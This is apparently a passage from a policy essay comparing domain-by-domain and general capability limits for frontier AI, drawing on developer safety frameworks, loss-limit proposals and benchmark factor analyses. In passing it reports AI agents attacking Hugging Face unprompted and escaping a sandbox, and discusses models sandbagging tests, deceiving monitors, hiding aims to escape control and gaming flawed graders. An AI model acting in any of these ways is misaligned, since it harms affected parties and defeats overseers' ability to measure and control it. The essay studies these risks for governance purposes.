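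| Rule | What the developer measures | By domain or overall | Step or level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trigger, 2023 | Effective compute; time | Overall | Step: fourfold, or three months | Dangerous-capability tests |
| Anthropic's trigger, 2024–25 | Gains on automated tests; time | Risk-relevant domains | Step: fourfold, or six months | Comprehensive testing |
| Anthropic's rule between reports, July 2026 | Whether a released model is significantly more capable | Left to judgement | Step, with no number | Published risk analysis |
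| Anthropic's thresholds, July 2026 | Weapons, sabotage and automated research | Mostly by domain | Level | The company's planned safeguards, with stronger ones recommended for the industry |
| OpenAI's High threshold, 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement | Domain | Level | Safeguards before release; security |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold, 2025 | The same three fields | Domain | Level | Safeguards during development; a halt until OpenAI specifies them |
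| Google DeepMind's critical levels, 2025 | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research | Domain | Level, with an earlier alert | Security and safeguards |
| EU Code's risk tiers | Four categories of risk | Domain | Level, with a margin | No release unless the risk is acceptable |
| EU Code's "similarly safe" test | Light benchmarks for each risk | Domain | Step of about zero | Lighter assessment if the model passes |

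Most of these rules set levels by domain and use steps only to decide when to test or how thoroughly. None of them limits how much a model can improve in one domain at once. A developer's model could go from harmless to just below High in a single release without breaking any rule in the table, provided the developer did the tests and published the reports.

### What a domain step limit would add

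A level threshold requires safeguards once a model's ability in a domain reaches a set level. A domain step limit would also restrict how much a new model could improve on the previous one in that domain until the developer had finished its tests or safeguards. If the previous model was below the threshold, the new one could then exceed the threshold only by less than the permitted step. Without the limit, the first model to cross the threshold could be any distance above it.

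Safeguards work only up to some level of capability. A filter that stops a model from giving dangerous advice may hold against the tricks people have tried on slightly weaker models but fail on a much stronger one. If the developer has good reason to trust its safeguards up to a distance m above the threshold, a step limit no larger than m keeps the first model to cross the threshold within that range.

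A step limit would also give the developer time to prepare for the next threshold. Suppose High is at 10 on a scale of hacking ability and Critical is at 16, with a limit of 2 points for each release. After a model just below 10, the next three releases could reach at most just below 12, 14 and 16, so a model could reach Critical no sooner than three releases after the first High model. If the developer had to wait a month between releases, it would have at least three months to prepare the Critical safeguards. The existing level thresholds don't guarantee this time, because one model could cross both at once.

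The limit would be useful even if L, the official threshold, is in the wrong place. Nobody knows exactly how much virology a model must know before a novice can use it to make a weapon. If the danger begins well below L, small steps make it more likely that the first signs of trouble come from a model only slightly above the dangerous level.

A limit on the gain in each domain would be harder to apply than a level threshold. A developer can't know how much a model will improve before training it, so the limit would have to apply to copies saved during training, or to the use and release of the finished model. It would also need a scale on which a gain of 2 points means much the same from a starting score of 4 as from 14, and tests precise enough to tell a gain of 2 from one of 3. Raw percentages don't work because a rise from 40% to 60% may represent much less new ability than a rise from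 1% to 10%.

### How exact the existing thresholds are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), a review from the research group SaferAI, suggests that companies are some way from having such scales. The review scored the policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under these criteria, each company should state the greatest risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then define measurable signs of that risk and, for each sign, a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once the sign is reached.

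All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation as a whole was 17%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 39%, the lowest such maximum among the review's four areas. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median overall score was 18%.

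These scores are judgements against an ideal that established industries took decades to approach, and they measure what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. The review also came before Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's promised revision. But the problem it describes is visible in OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI's general policy defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. That bar is far lower, yet the framework's upper two tiers for weapons have the same wording as High and Critical in the general policy. If OpenAI had based the tiers on the amount of harm it was willing to risk, they would probably differ.

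Some vagueness is deliberate. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a numerical threshold for a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. A model reached it by completing at least half of a set of tasks, each at least once in ten attempts. In 2024 the company dropped fixed tests and instead required a written argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, because tests chosen beforehand might miss new risks or trigger too early. Doing without fixed tests seems reasonable for a level threshold, where experts can weigh several kinds of evidence. It is a more serious problem for a domain step limit, because measuring a step means subtracting one model's score from another's.

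Vague thresholds are also hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A regulator could hardly fine a company for releasing a "significantly more capable" model if the framework didn't define how much more capable that meant.

### The list of domains is incomplete

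Limits on listed domains give no protection in unlisted ones, and nobody can list every skill that might one day help cause mass harm. Most of the companies in SaferAI's review scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their lists also differ. OpenAI has a threshold for cybersecurity, but the July 2026 version of Anthropic's list does not, and in 2024 and 2025 Anthropic promised only to keep assessing cyber risks. Manipulation is on the EU's list, but in 2024 Anthropic thought persuasive AI was not understood well enough to include in its commitments.

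OpenAI's criteria make the difficulty worse. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if it can measure it, so even a dangerous skill stays off the main list if there is no good test for it. Such a skill can go on a second list, which OpenAI calls research categories. In 2025 these included a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction, to hide its abilities during tests, and to undermine its safeguards.

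The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved at least two of these skills alongside hacking, since OpenAI's agents acted at length without being told to attack. The 2025 framework covered the risk that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might escape its controls, and required protection against it for large-scale internal use, but the attack happened during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the following month, says the company needs an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

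OpenAI has the most developed set of domain thresholds, but some of the rules it added after its worst incident apply regardless of domain. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools if the model is at least as capable as one it calls Sol. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposes that structured safety documentation should come before any further frontier reinforcement learning, whatever skill the training is meant to improve.

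Supporters of domain limits can reply that the lists can be extended. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024, and OpenAI made self-improvement a tracked category in 2025. Any new route to mass harm will probably also require skills already on the list. A model that could attack a water supply, for example, would need to be good at hacking or chemistry. And a general cap protects against unlisted skills only if they show up in the general measure, where a skill that no one has thought to test has a weight of zero.

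The last reply seems to me only half right, because it covers only a jump in one unlisted skill while nothing else changes. If an unlisted skill improves because the model has become better at most things, the index will rise too, and a general cap will slow that improvement even though nobody knows the skill exists. Domain limits can't do this. How much protection the general cap would offer therefore depends on how often unknown dangers arise as part of a broad improvement.

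### A level threshold may be enough

The other main objection comes from people who accept domain-by-domain rules but doubt that the rules need to limit the size of each step. If a company tests every model before release and adds the right safeguards when one reaches a threshold, it makes little difference whether the model got there gradually or in one jump. Both Anthropic and OpenAI activated stronger safeguards for biology in 2025 without any cap on how much a model's capabilities could grow in one step. A step limit would add delay and disputes about measurement, with no benefit while models remain far below the threshold.

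OpenAI's Astra model was a test of this approach in cybersecurity. In December 2025, OpenAI was still preparing for models that might reach High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. By 18 August, it required its strictest security for work with Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools. Many tasks remained paused until they met the new standard. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model and described the stronger safeguards that release would require.

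The threshold worked in one way. It gave a clear warning about the right domain, and OpenAI acted before it was certain. The warning and the Hugging Face attack also led OpenAI to slow down more generally. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and on 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold while it did smaller runs to check its safeguards. These measures were a kind of step limit, which OpenAI improvised after the warning.

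But much of the protection arrived late. The 2025 framework had left the Critical safeguards for later, and in August 2026 OpenAI was still moving its research onto more secure systems, at what it called great cost and delay. A limit on cyber steps earlier in the year might have given OpenAI time to finish that work before it had a model that required such security. The limit might also have made little difference if OpenAI had used the extra months for something else.

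A level threshold also relies on an assumption about step size, even if the company doesn't state it. A threshold set below the dangerous level has to leave a gap larger than the most a model can gain before the next tests. Anthropic's 2023 buffer was sixfold because it tested at every fourfold increase, and that buffer would have been too small for tests at every tenfold increase. A company without a step limit can compensate by testing more often during training or by setting its threshold lower, as OpenAI does in effect when it treats a threshold as crossed because it can't rule that out. Near a dangerous level, though, a very low threshold would put strict safeguards on many models that don't need them. Capping the next gain in that one domain, as Anthropic's 2024 footnote allowed, might then be less burdensome.

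## The case for limits on general capability

People who prefer a limit on general capability expect broad improvement to create new dangers, including some in domains that nobody has listed. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published the main proposals in November and December 2026. Both companies want some general limit, but they disagree about what it should measure.

### A limit on pretraining loss

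Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November to support a proposal. If most techniques only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, surprising new abilities should come mainly from better pretraining, whether or not anyone was aiming for them. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists his figures alongside the abilities he says arrived with them. The middle column below converts each loss into e^(−loss), the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token.

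| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token | What arrived, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | 45% or more | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
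| Not yet built | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Although these improvements look modest, Pachocki says that solutions to long-standing mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread soon after OpenAI switched to the model at about 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and that work on controlling and monitoring models is unlikely to speed up as much.

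Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which Pachocki admits that he does not know what the abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. A limit on loss would delay these abilities even if nobody had identified or tested for them.

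Pachocki also expects the main methods of checking models to get worse as models become more aware of when someone is testing or training them. A model that recognised a virology test could deliberately do badly on it to stay under a domain limit. This problem probably affects loss less, because developers measure loss on plain text prediction before post-training.

Developers would have to reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI before crossing each of the common limits he proposes. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Like the limit, such a safeguard would apply across domains. It could reveal a plan to sabotage a research project as well as a plan to break into a server, so the developer would not need to know in advance which skill had improved.

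The evidence that abilities follow loss is thin, since it comes from a short series from one company that was changing its post-training methods during the same years. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pachocki can reply that pretraining at GPT-4's level made reasoning models possible. But then loss is only a condition for new abilities and can't be used to predict when they will arrive. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Without such predictions, choosing a limit of 0.70 rather than 0.72 is a guess.

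### Problems with loss that Pachocki concedes

Pachocki names four drawbacks himself. The easiest to fix is that companies' figures are not comparable. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln p adding up to 900 for each. A developer that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens would report a loss of 0.90 per token, and one that splits it into 1,300 would report 0.69. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit than they were. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

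A loss figure, like an index score, also does not show what a model can do or which safeguards it needs. According to KIberblick, researchers at Google DeepMind showed in January that a model with lower perplexity is not necessarily better.

Pachocki concedes, too, that reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. This became the centre of Anthropic's reply.

The remaining problem is that nobody knows how low loss can go. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect predictor, so loss must have a floor above zero. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only about a sixth. Equal steps in loss may therefore correspond to very unequal steps in ability, and limits spaced 0.05 apart could become far too loose near the floor.

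The unknown floor and the gap between loss and practical tests both make it harder to decide when to slow down. Larsen and colleagues think it is already time to slow down, because methods of control, security and society's preparations are all inadequate, so neither problem worries them much. This reply supports an immediate limit better than a series of limits, because a series would still need a reason for where to place each one.

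On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman turned the idea into a broader policy. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes its two principles. The first is that developers should agree on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may be relative to people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that passing each threshold should require proof of adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

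They want to measure capability by perplexity, which they call the "closest approximation of model IQ" that OpenAI has. But perplexity does not compare models with people, so it cannot by itself show how far a model exceeds them. Their proposal also does not specify where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They want all developers to accept the same limits so that the careful ones do not fall behind. OpenAI says it bore "a real competitive cost" in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

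### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve, and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he gave three reasons why a complete system of limits would need more than loss.

Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his loss and AECI figures for four OpenAI models. The last column adds public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which lists models released up to December 2025.

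| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002 and the AECI rose by 22 points. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, a much larger pretrained model, loss fell fourteen times as much but the AECI rose by only 10 points. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. A limit at an AECI of 140 would have stopped o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. Kaplan adds three Claude Sonnet models, whose losses were also almost equal while their index scores rose.

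The four OpenAI models rank in the same order on the public scores, so the result does not depend on Anthropic's internal tests. The 90% intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap: GPT-4.5's ends at about 139 and o3's begins at about 144. Both indexes could still overstate the capability of reasoning models if they rely heavily on problems with checkable answers. Even so, a limit on loss alone would have missed most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

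Kaplan also objects that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model by changing the training method, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. Its loss becomes infinite the first time the test text contains a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable.

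Less obvious tricks could also work. Suppose a developer trained a model to assign one in ten correct tokens a tenth of their usual probability. Its loss would rise by 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23. For the model with a loss of 0.76, that would mean a return to 0.99, the level of GPT-3.5. If a little more training could undo the change, the developer would have hidden four years of progress.

Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch much of this by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training the model to bring out any skill the company had hidden. They are less sure about honest changes that have the same effect. A company might have good technical reasons to start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to change how it splits text, and it would be hard to say whether the company was cheating.

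Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that do not do what people intend. If a grader can be fooled, training rewards the model for fooling it. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks and graders, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes in his account of Kaplan's post that companies might also use the time under a limit to find better training methods.

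This objection matters especially for uneven gains, because a limit that moved effort from pretraining to post-training would move it to the stage where a developer can most easily deliberately improve one skill. The loss figure would not reflect that improvement.

### Other general measures

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add three others: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He does not ask for separate limits on cyber and biology. If each measure had its own limit and developers had to stay within all of them, o3 would have broken the limit on the capability index and GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit on loss.

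Kaplan chose these measures with one danger in mind, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. He says developers must avoid this without human oversight. The second and third measures indicate whether AI is driving the research and whether people could tell if something went wrong. Both are narrower than an index, so a model that suddenly became very good at deceiving its monitors would exceed the limit on evasion even if its average step were small. Kaplan's set is therefore closer to a short list of domains relevant to one kind of disaster than to a single average.

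Compute would not be a good substitute. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, although some of them advanced the frontier. He still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers loss to compute because much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

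However, AI's contribution to AI research is hard to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its compute. METR examined the first of these questions with unusual access to the company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. An outside regulator would have trouble enforcing a limit on a quantity that the company cannot yet measure with confidence.

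In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither possible nor desirable. 凤凰网 describes the idea as a waiting period after a new model finishes training, during which the company would not develop stronger AI using internal models that advance the frontier. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November is an early version.

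A short wait between generations of a self-improving system might matter. Suppose the first generation takes 80 days to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations would take about 160 days, and on paper any number of further generations would take almost no extra time. With a 14-day wait between generations, the first ten would take about 286 days, and each further one would add at least 14 days. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

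The rule would slow this loop without requiring anyone to measure hacking or biology capabilities. But it would not limit how much each generation could improve, and it would still have to define which models advance the frontier. Anthropic would presumably use an index for that, so a model with a large gain in one domain but an unremarkable average might not count.

### Why an incomplete limit might still help

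Larsen and colleagues consider a simple version of the loss proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss than today's models for at least the next few months. They accept most of the criticisms and still conclude that the proposal would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down.

They think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably build still smarter AI despite the limit, so a lasting slowdown would have to restrict more than loss. They think this makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, because companies could extend a first agreed standard.

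This addresses the complaint that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, but it does not fully address Kaplan's worry that a limit would lead to more of it. If he is right about the relative risks, the limit could make models less safe for a while even as it slowed their overall progress. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much post-training would happen without the limit, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to do as much as they can.

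Larsen and colleagues put more weight on overhang, progress that developers have made but not yet used. Suppose a limit held loss at 0.76 for a year while researchers discovered methods that would have cut it by 0.08. If the limit then ended, the next model could go straight to 0.68, the kind of large step the limit was meant to prevent. Someone could also steal the unused methods, or a company could break the agreement and leap ahead.

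Almost every method of slowing AI creates some overhang. Larsen and colleagues say a waiting period before deployment stores up finished capability, and moving compute away from research stores up compute. A limit on general capability would create more overhang than a limit on loss, because a limit on loss lets post-training continue. Kaplan criticises this gap, but it also reduces overhang.

Overhang does more harm than good only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained beforehand. Regulators could reduce overhang by raising the limit in small stages. Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal much more strongly if it restricted research into better pretraining methods as well as the use of those methods. They also want a third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's post does not provide for. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls perplexity a natural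 quantity to limit in many possible arrangements.

### When general measures disagree

Cotra and Denain estimate that progress on OpenAI's loss series became about seven times faster in February 2026. Two general measures of capability, the ECI and METR's MCI, show no matching acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use the MCI in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

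Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration in the indexes to April 2024, after which the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast as before. Loss at OpenAI was almost flat at the time. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are about 26 points apart on the ECI, but under a limit on loss, they would have counted as nearly the same model.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation, published by METR on 5 December, for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. Models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text (output tokens) while working on a problem. If newer models have better pretraining but gain less from reasoning at length, the two effects could partly cancel in an index.

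Suppose an older model would score 130 if it answered immediately and 150 after long reasoning, while a newer one would score 140 and 152. Better pretraining has added 10 points, but the published scores differ by only 2. If the developer later taught the newer model to use its tokens as well as the older one did, its score would rise to 160 without more pretraining. The loss figure would then have been an early warning of a gain that was not yet visible in the index. METR offers this only as a hypothesis.

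The break in the loss series may also have a more ordinary cause. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Several larger training runs could have followed quickly because the compute was already available. If so, the sevenfold acceleration is mostly catch-up and need not continue. Loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in late 2026, roughly a quarter of the recent rate.

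The figures may be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The series also may not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the break, and the token change happened in 2024, so it is very unlikely to have caused a break in 2026.

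Even a single index can hide differences between companies. In a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the ECI trend by developer. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies sped up because they moved to large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic did later. If so, each company's trend shows only one acceleration, although someone who looked only at the leading models might think the whole field had sped up twice.

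A step limit would have restricted different releases depending on the measure. A limit of 0.05 on loss would have allowed every step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and then stopped progress about every four months from February 2026. A limit of 10 points on the ECI would have blocked the 14-point step from GPT-4o to o1. Stopping when either limit is exceeded would reduce the chance of missing a broad gain but cause more delays.

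### Loss of control and misuse

The best reason to prefer limits on general capability is that an AI would need many skills to escape human control and stay free of it. It would have to plan over long periods, write reliable software, understand what its overseers could see, hide its aims, and obtain money or computers. Great skill at one of these would not help much if it failed at another.

Suppose a dangerous task requires n skills, and p_i is the probability that the model is good enough at skill i. If the skills are independent, the chance that the model is good enough at all of them is the product of the p_i, which is at most their average raised to the power n. With five skills and an average of 30%, the chance is at most 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, however uneven the model's abilities are. A limit on the average therefore limits the chance that the model can do the task.

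Low general capability does not limit misuse in the same way, because the people misusing a model can supply what it lacks. A group that already has a laboratory, money and the will to kill may need help only with virology. The group's chance of success then depends mainly on the model's probability of success at that one skill, which could be 100% even if the average across all five skills was still 30%.

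An important exception to the argument about loss of control is an AI that is very good at AI research. It might not need the other skills at first, because it could build a successor that had them. Larsen and colleagues' superhuman AI researcher is one example, and post-training focused on coding and experiments might produce it without a large rise in a broad index. This is a good reason to prefer Kaplan's set of measures to either loss or an index alone, since one of his measures directly tracks AI's effect on research.

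A model could become far better at helping people make pathogens without much change in any of Amodei's measures. He treats misuse as a separate problem, which depends on the safeguards developers use and how they test them, and his proposed legislation combines the speed limit with requirements for risk assessment and testing. Anthropic also keeps its thresholds for the level of capability in chemical and biological weapons. But a company could satisfy every general limit proposed so far and still release a model that had passed the biology threshold by a wide margin in a single step.

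## Do capabilities rise together?

Researchers have mostly studied whether skills rise together by looking for a single pattern across many models' benchmark scores, and they have found a strong one. But the same scores can be consistent with either even or uneven gains from each model to the next.

### How principal component analysis works

The usual method starts from a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. With two benchmarks, each model is a point on a graph. When models that do well on one test also do well on the other, the points form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that line summarises both scores, and its distance from the line shows how much better it is at one test than the summary suggests. With eight benchmarks, the graph has eight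 axes, but the calculation is the same.

An analyst usually first rescales each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If z_j is a model's rescaled score on benchmark j, the first component is the weighted sum Σ w_j z_j that varies most across the models, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. This component explains a share of the variation equal to its variance divided by the number of benchmarks. For two benchmarks with a positive correlation of r, the share is (1 + r)/2. A correlation of 0.8 gives 90%, but two unrelated benchmarks still give 50%. With eight unrelated benchmarks and many models, the share is not much above 12%.

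If the weights are all positive and similar, the first component is close to a plain average of the benchmark scores. It is then an estimate of the general factor, the variation in scores that all the benchmarks share.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and programming. The first principal component of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

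They also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, using results from models weaker than GPT-3.5. This is good evidence for a general limit, since simple test scores were enough to forecast a more complex ability. But the prediction relied heavily on programming skill, so an average of all the tests might have been less accurate.

The main analysis covered only pretrained models that had not been post-trained. Ruan and colleagues got similar results for a set of post-trained models that included GPT-4 and Claude 2, but those models came out before reinforcement learning produced o3 from GPT-4o with almost no change in loss.

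Epoch AI ran the same kind of analysis on the data behind its capability index, which then drew on 39 benchmarks. It kept only the benchmarks created since 2023 and the models with at least eight scores, and did not state how many models remained. The first component explained about half of the variation. This share may have been lower than Ruan's because the tests were more varied, ranging from questions about videos to a factory-building game.

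Epoch AI's second component, "Claudiness", was a pattern of strength at agentic tasks and weakness at vision. Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on it, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of the scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five core tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and hard science questions. The first component explained 90% of the variation in these models' scores on the core tests. Krakauer puts the usual figure for people taking intelligence tests at 40–60%, and cites a study by Ilić and Gignac that found about 66% for 591 language models on 12 benchmarks.

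Krakauer also repeated the analysis for separate periods and after removing the general upward trend over time.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, pretrained models | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Not stated | Up to 39 | About 50% |
| Krakauer, models with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same models, time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
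| Models from March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Models from April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| Models from September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer concludes that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and then weakened as reasoning models arrived and developers began to specialise. The figure for the last period is weak evidence of that decline because it comes from only four models. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would typically explain about 60% of the variation by chance. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Strong models were also close to full marks on some of the tests by then, which left little real variation for a general factor to explain.

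Krakauer's evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor has a similar problem. After subtracting that factor, seven of the ten pairs of tests had negative correlations, and the average was −0.24. But subtracting a model's average over five tests leaves five numbers that add up to zero, so a high number on one test forces others to be lower. Pure noise would give an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive pairs are more informative. School arithmetic was correlated with programming (0.53), and competition mathematics with hard science (0.59), so a model could be better at both subjects in one of these pairs than its general level would suggest.

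### Differences across all models and changes between two

Even a share of 90% does not settle the question about step limits, because it comes from comparing weak models with strong ones, as do the rank correlations between benchmarks. The invented scores below are for four models that one company releases one after another.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Biology | Cyber | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
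| A | 10 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 38 | 40 | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 70 |
| D | 71 | 69 | 71 | 93 | 76 |

The first component explains about 99% of the variation in this table. From C to D, the average rises by 6 points because cyber rises by 21 and every other domain rises by 1. If cyber had also risen by 1, the first component would have explained only about one percentage point more of the variation, so someone who looked only at that percentage would almost certainly miss the jump.

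Real models are spread out similarly. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-NeoX-20B from April 2022 scores 87 and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 scores 154, a difference of 67 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5, released over six months in 2025, score about 143, 144 and 150. A step limit would apply to gaps like the one and six points between these Claude releases, but a table of all these models mostly describes differences across the 67-point range.

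When Krakauer added models to the table one at a time in order of release, the first component's share on four tests never fell below 90% and ended at 93%. Among the newest models alone it was only 64%, so the older models in the table kept the share high.

Krakauer comes closest to the right comparison by removing the time trend. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line of score against release date and analysed how far each model fell above or below it. The shared portion of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, about what one would expect if the trend were entirely shared. Of every 100 units of variation, 90 were shared and 10 were not, so removing 57 shared units leaves 33 shared units out of 43, or 77%.

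None of these researchers measured how much of the change from each model to its successor was shared across capabilities. Most of the remaining 77% may reflect the gap between strong and weak models, which can be large even among models of the same age. On Krakauer's general scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4 scores 58 and Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta released four months later, scores 0.

A simple example shows how much the two shares can differ. Suppose a model's ability in a domain is g + d, where g is its general capability and d is its domain residual. If g has a standard deviation of 15 index points across all models and d has one of 5, g explains 225/(225 + 25), or 90%, of the variation in ability.

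If a successor is 5 points more capable in general, the square of the shared change is 25. The change in the residual has a variance of 2 × 25 × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the residuals of successive models.

If residuals don't carry over at all, ρ is 0 and this variance is 50. Only a third of the change is shared, and the domain step typically differs from the average step by about 7 points. If residuals carry over almost completely, with a ρ of 0.95, the variance is 2.5, so 91% of the change is shared and the typical difference is 1.6 points. Both cases are consistent with the same 90%, but a general cap would work badly in the first and well enough in the second.

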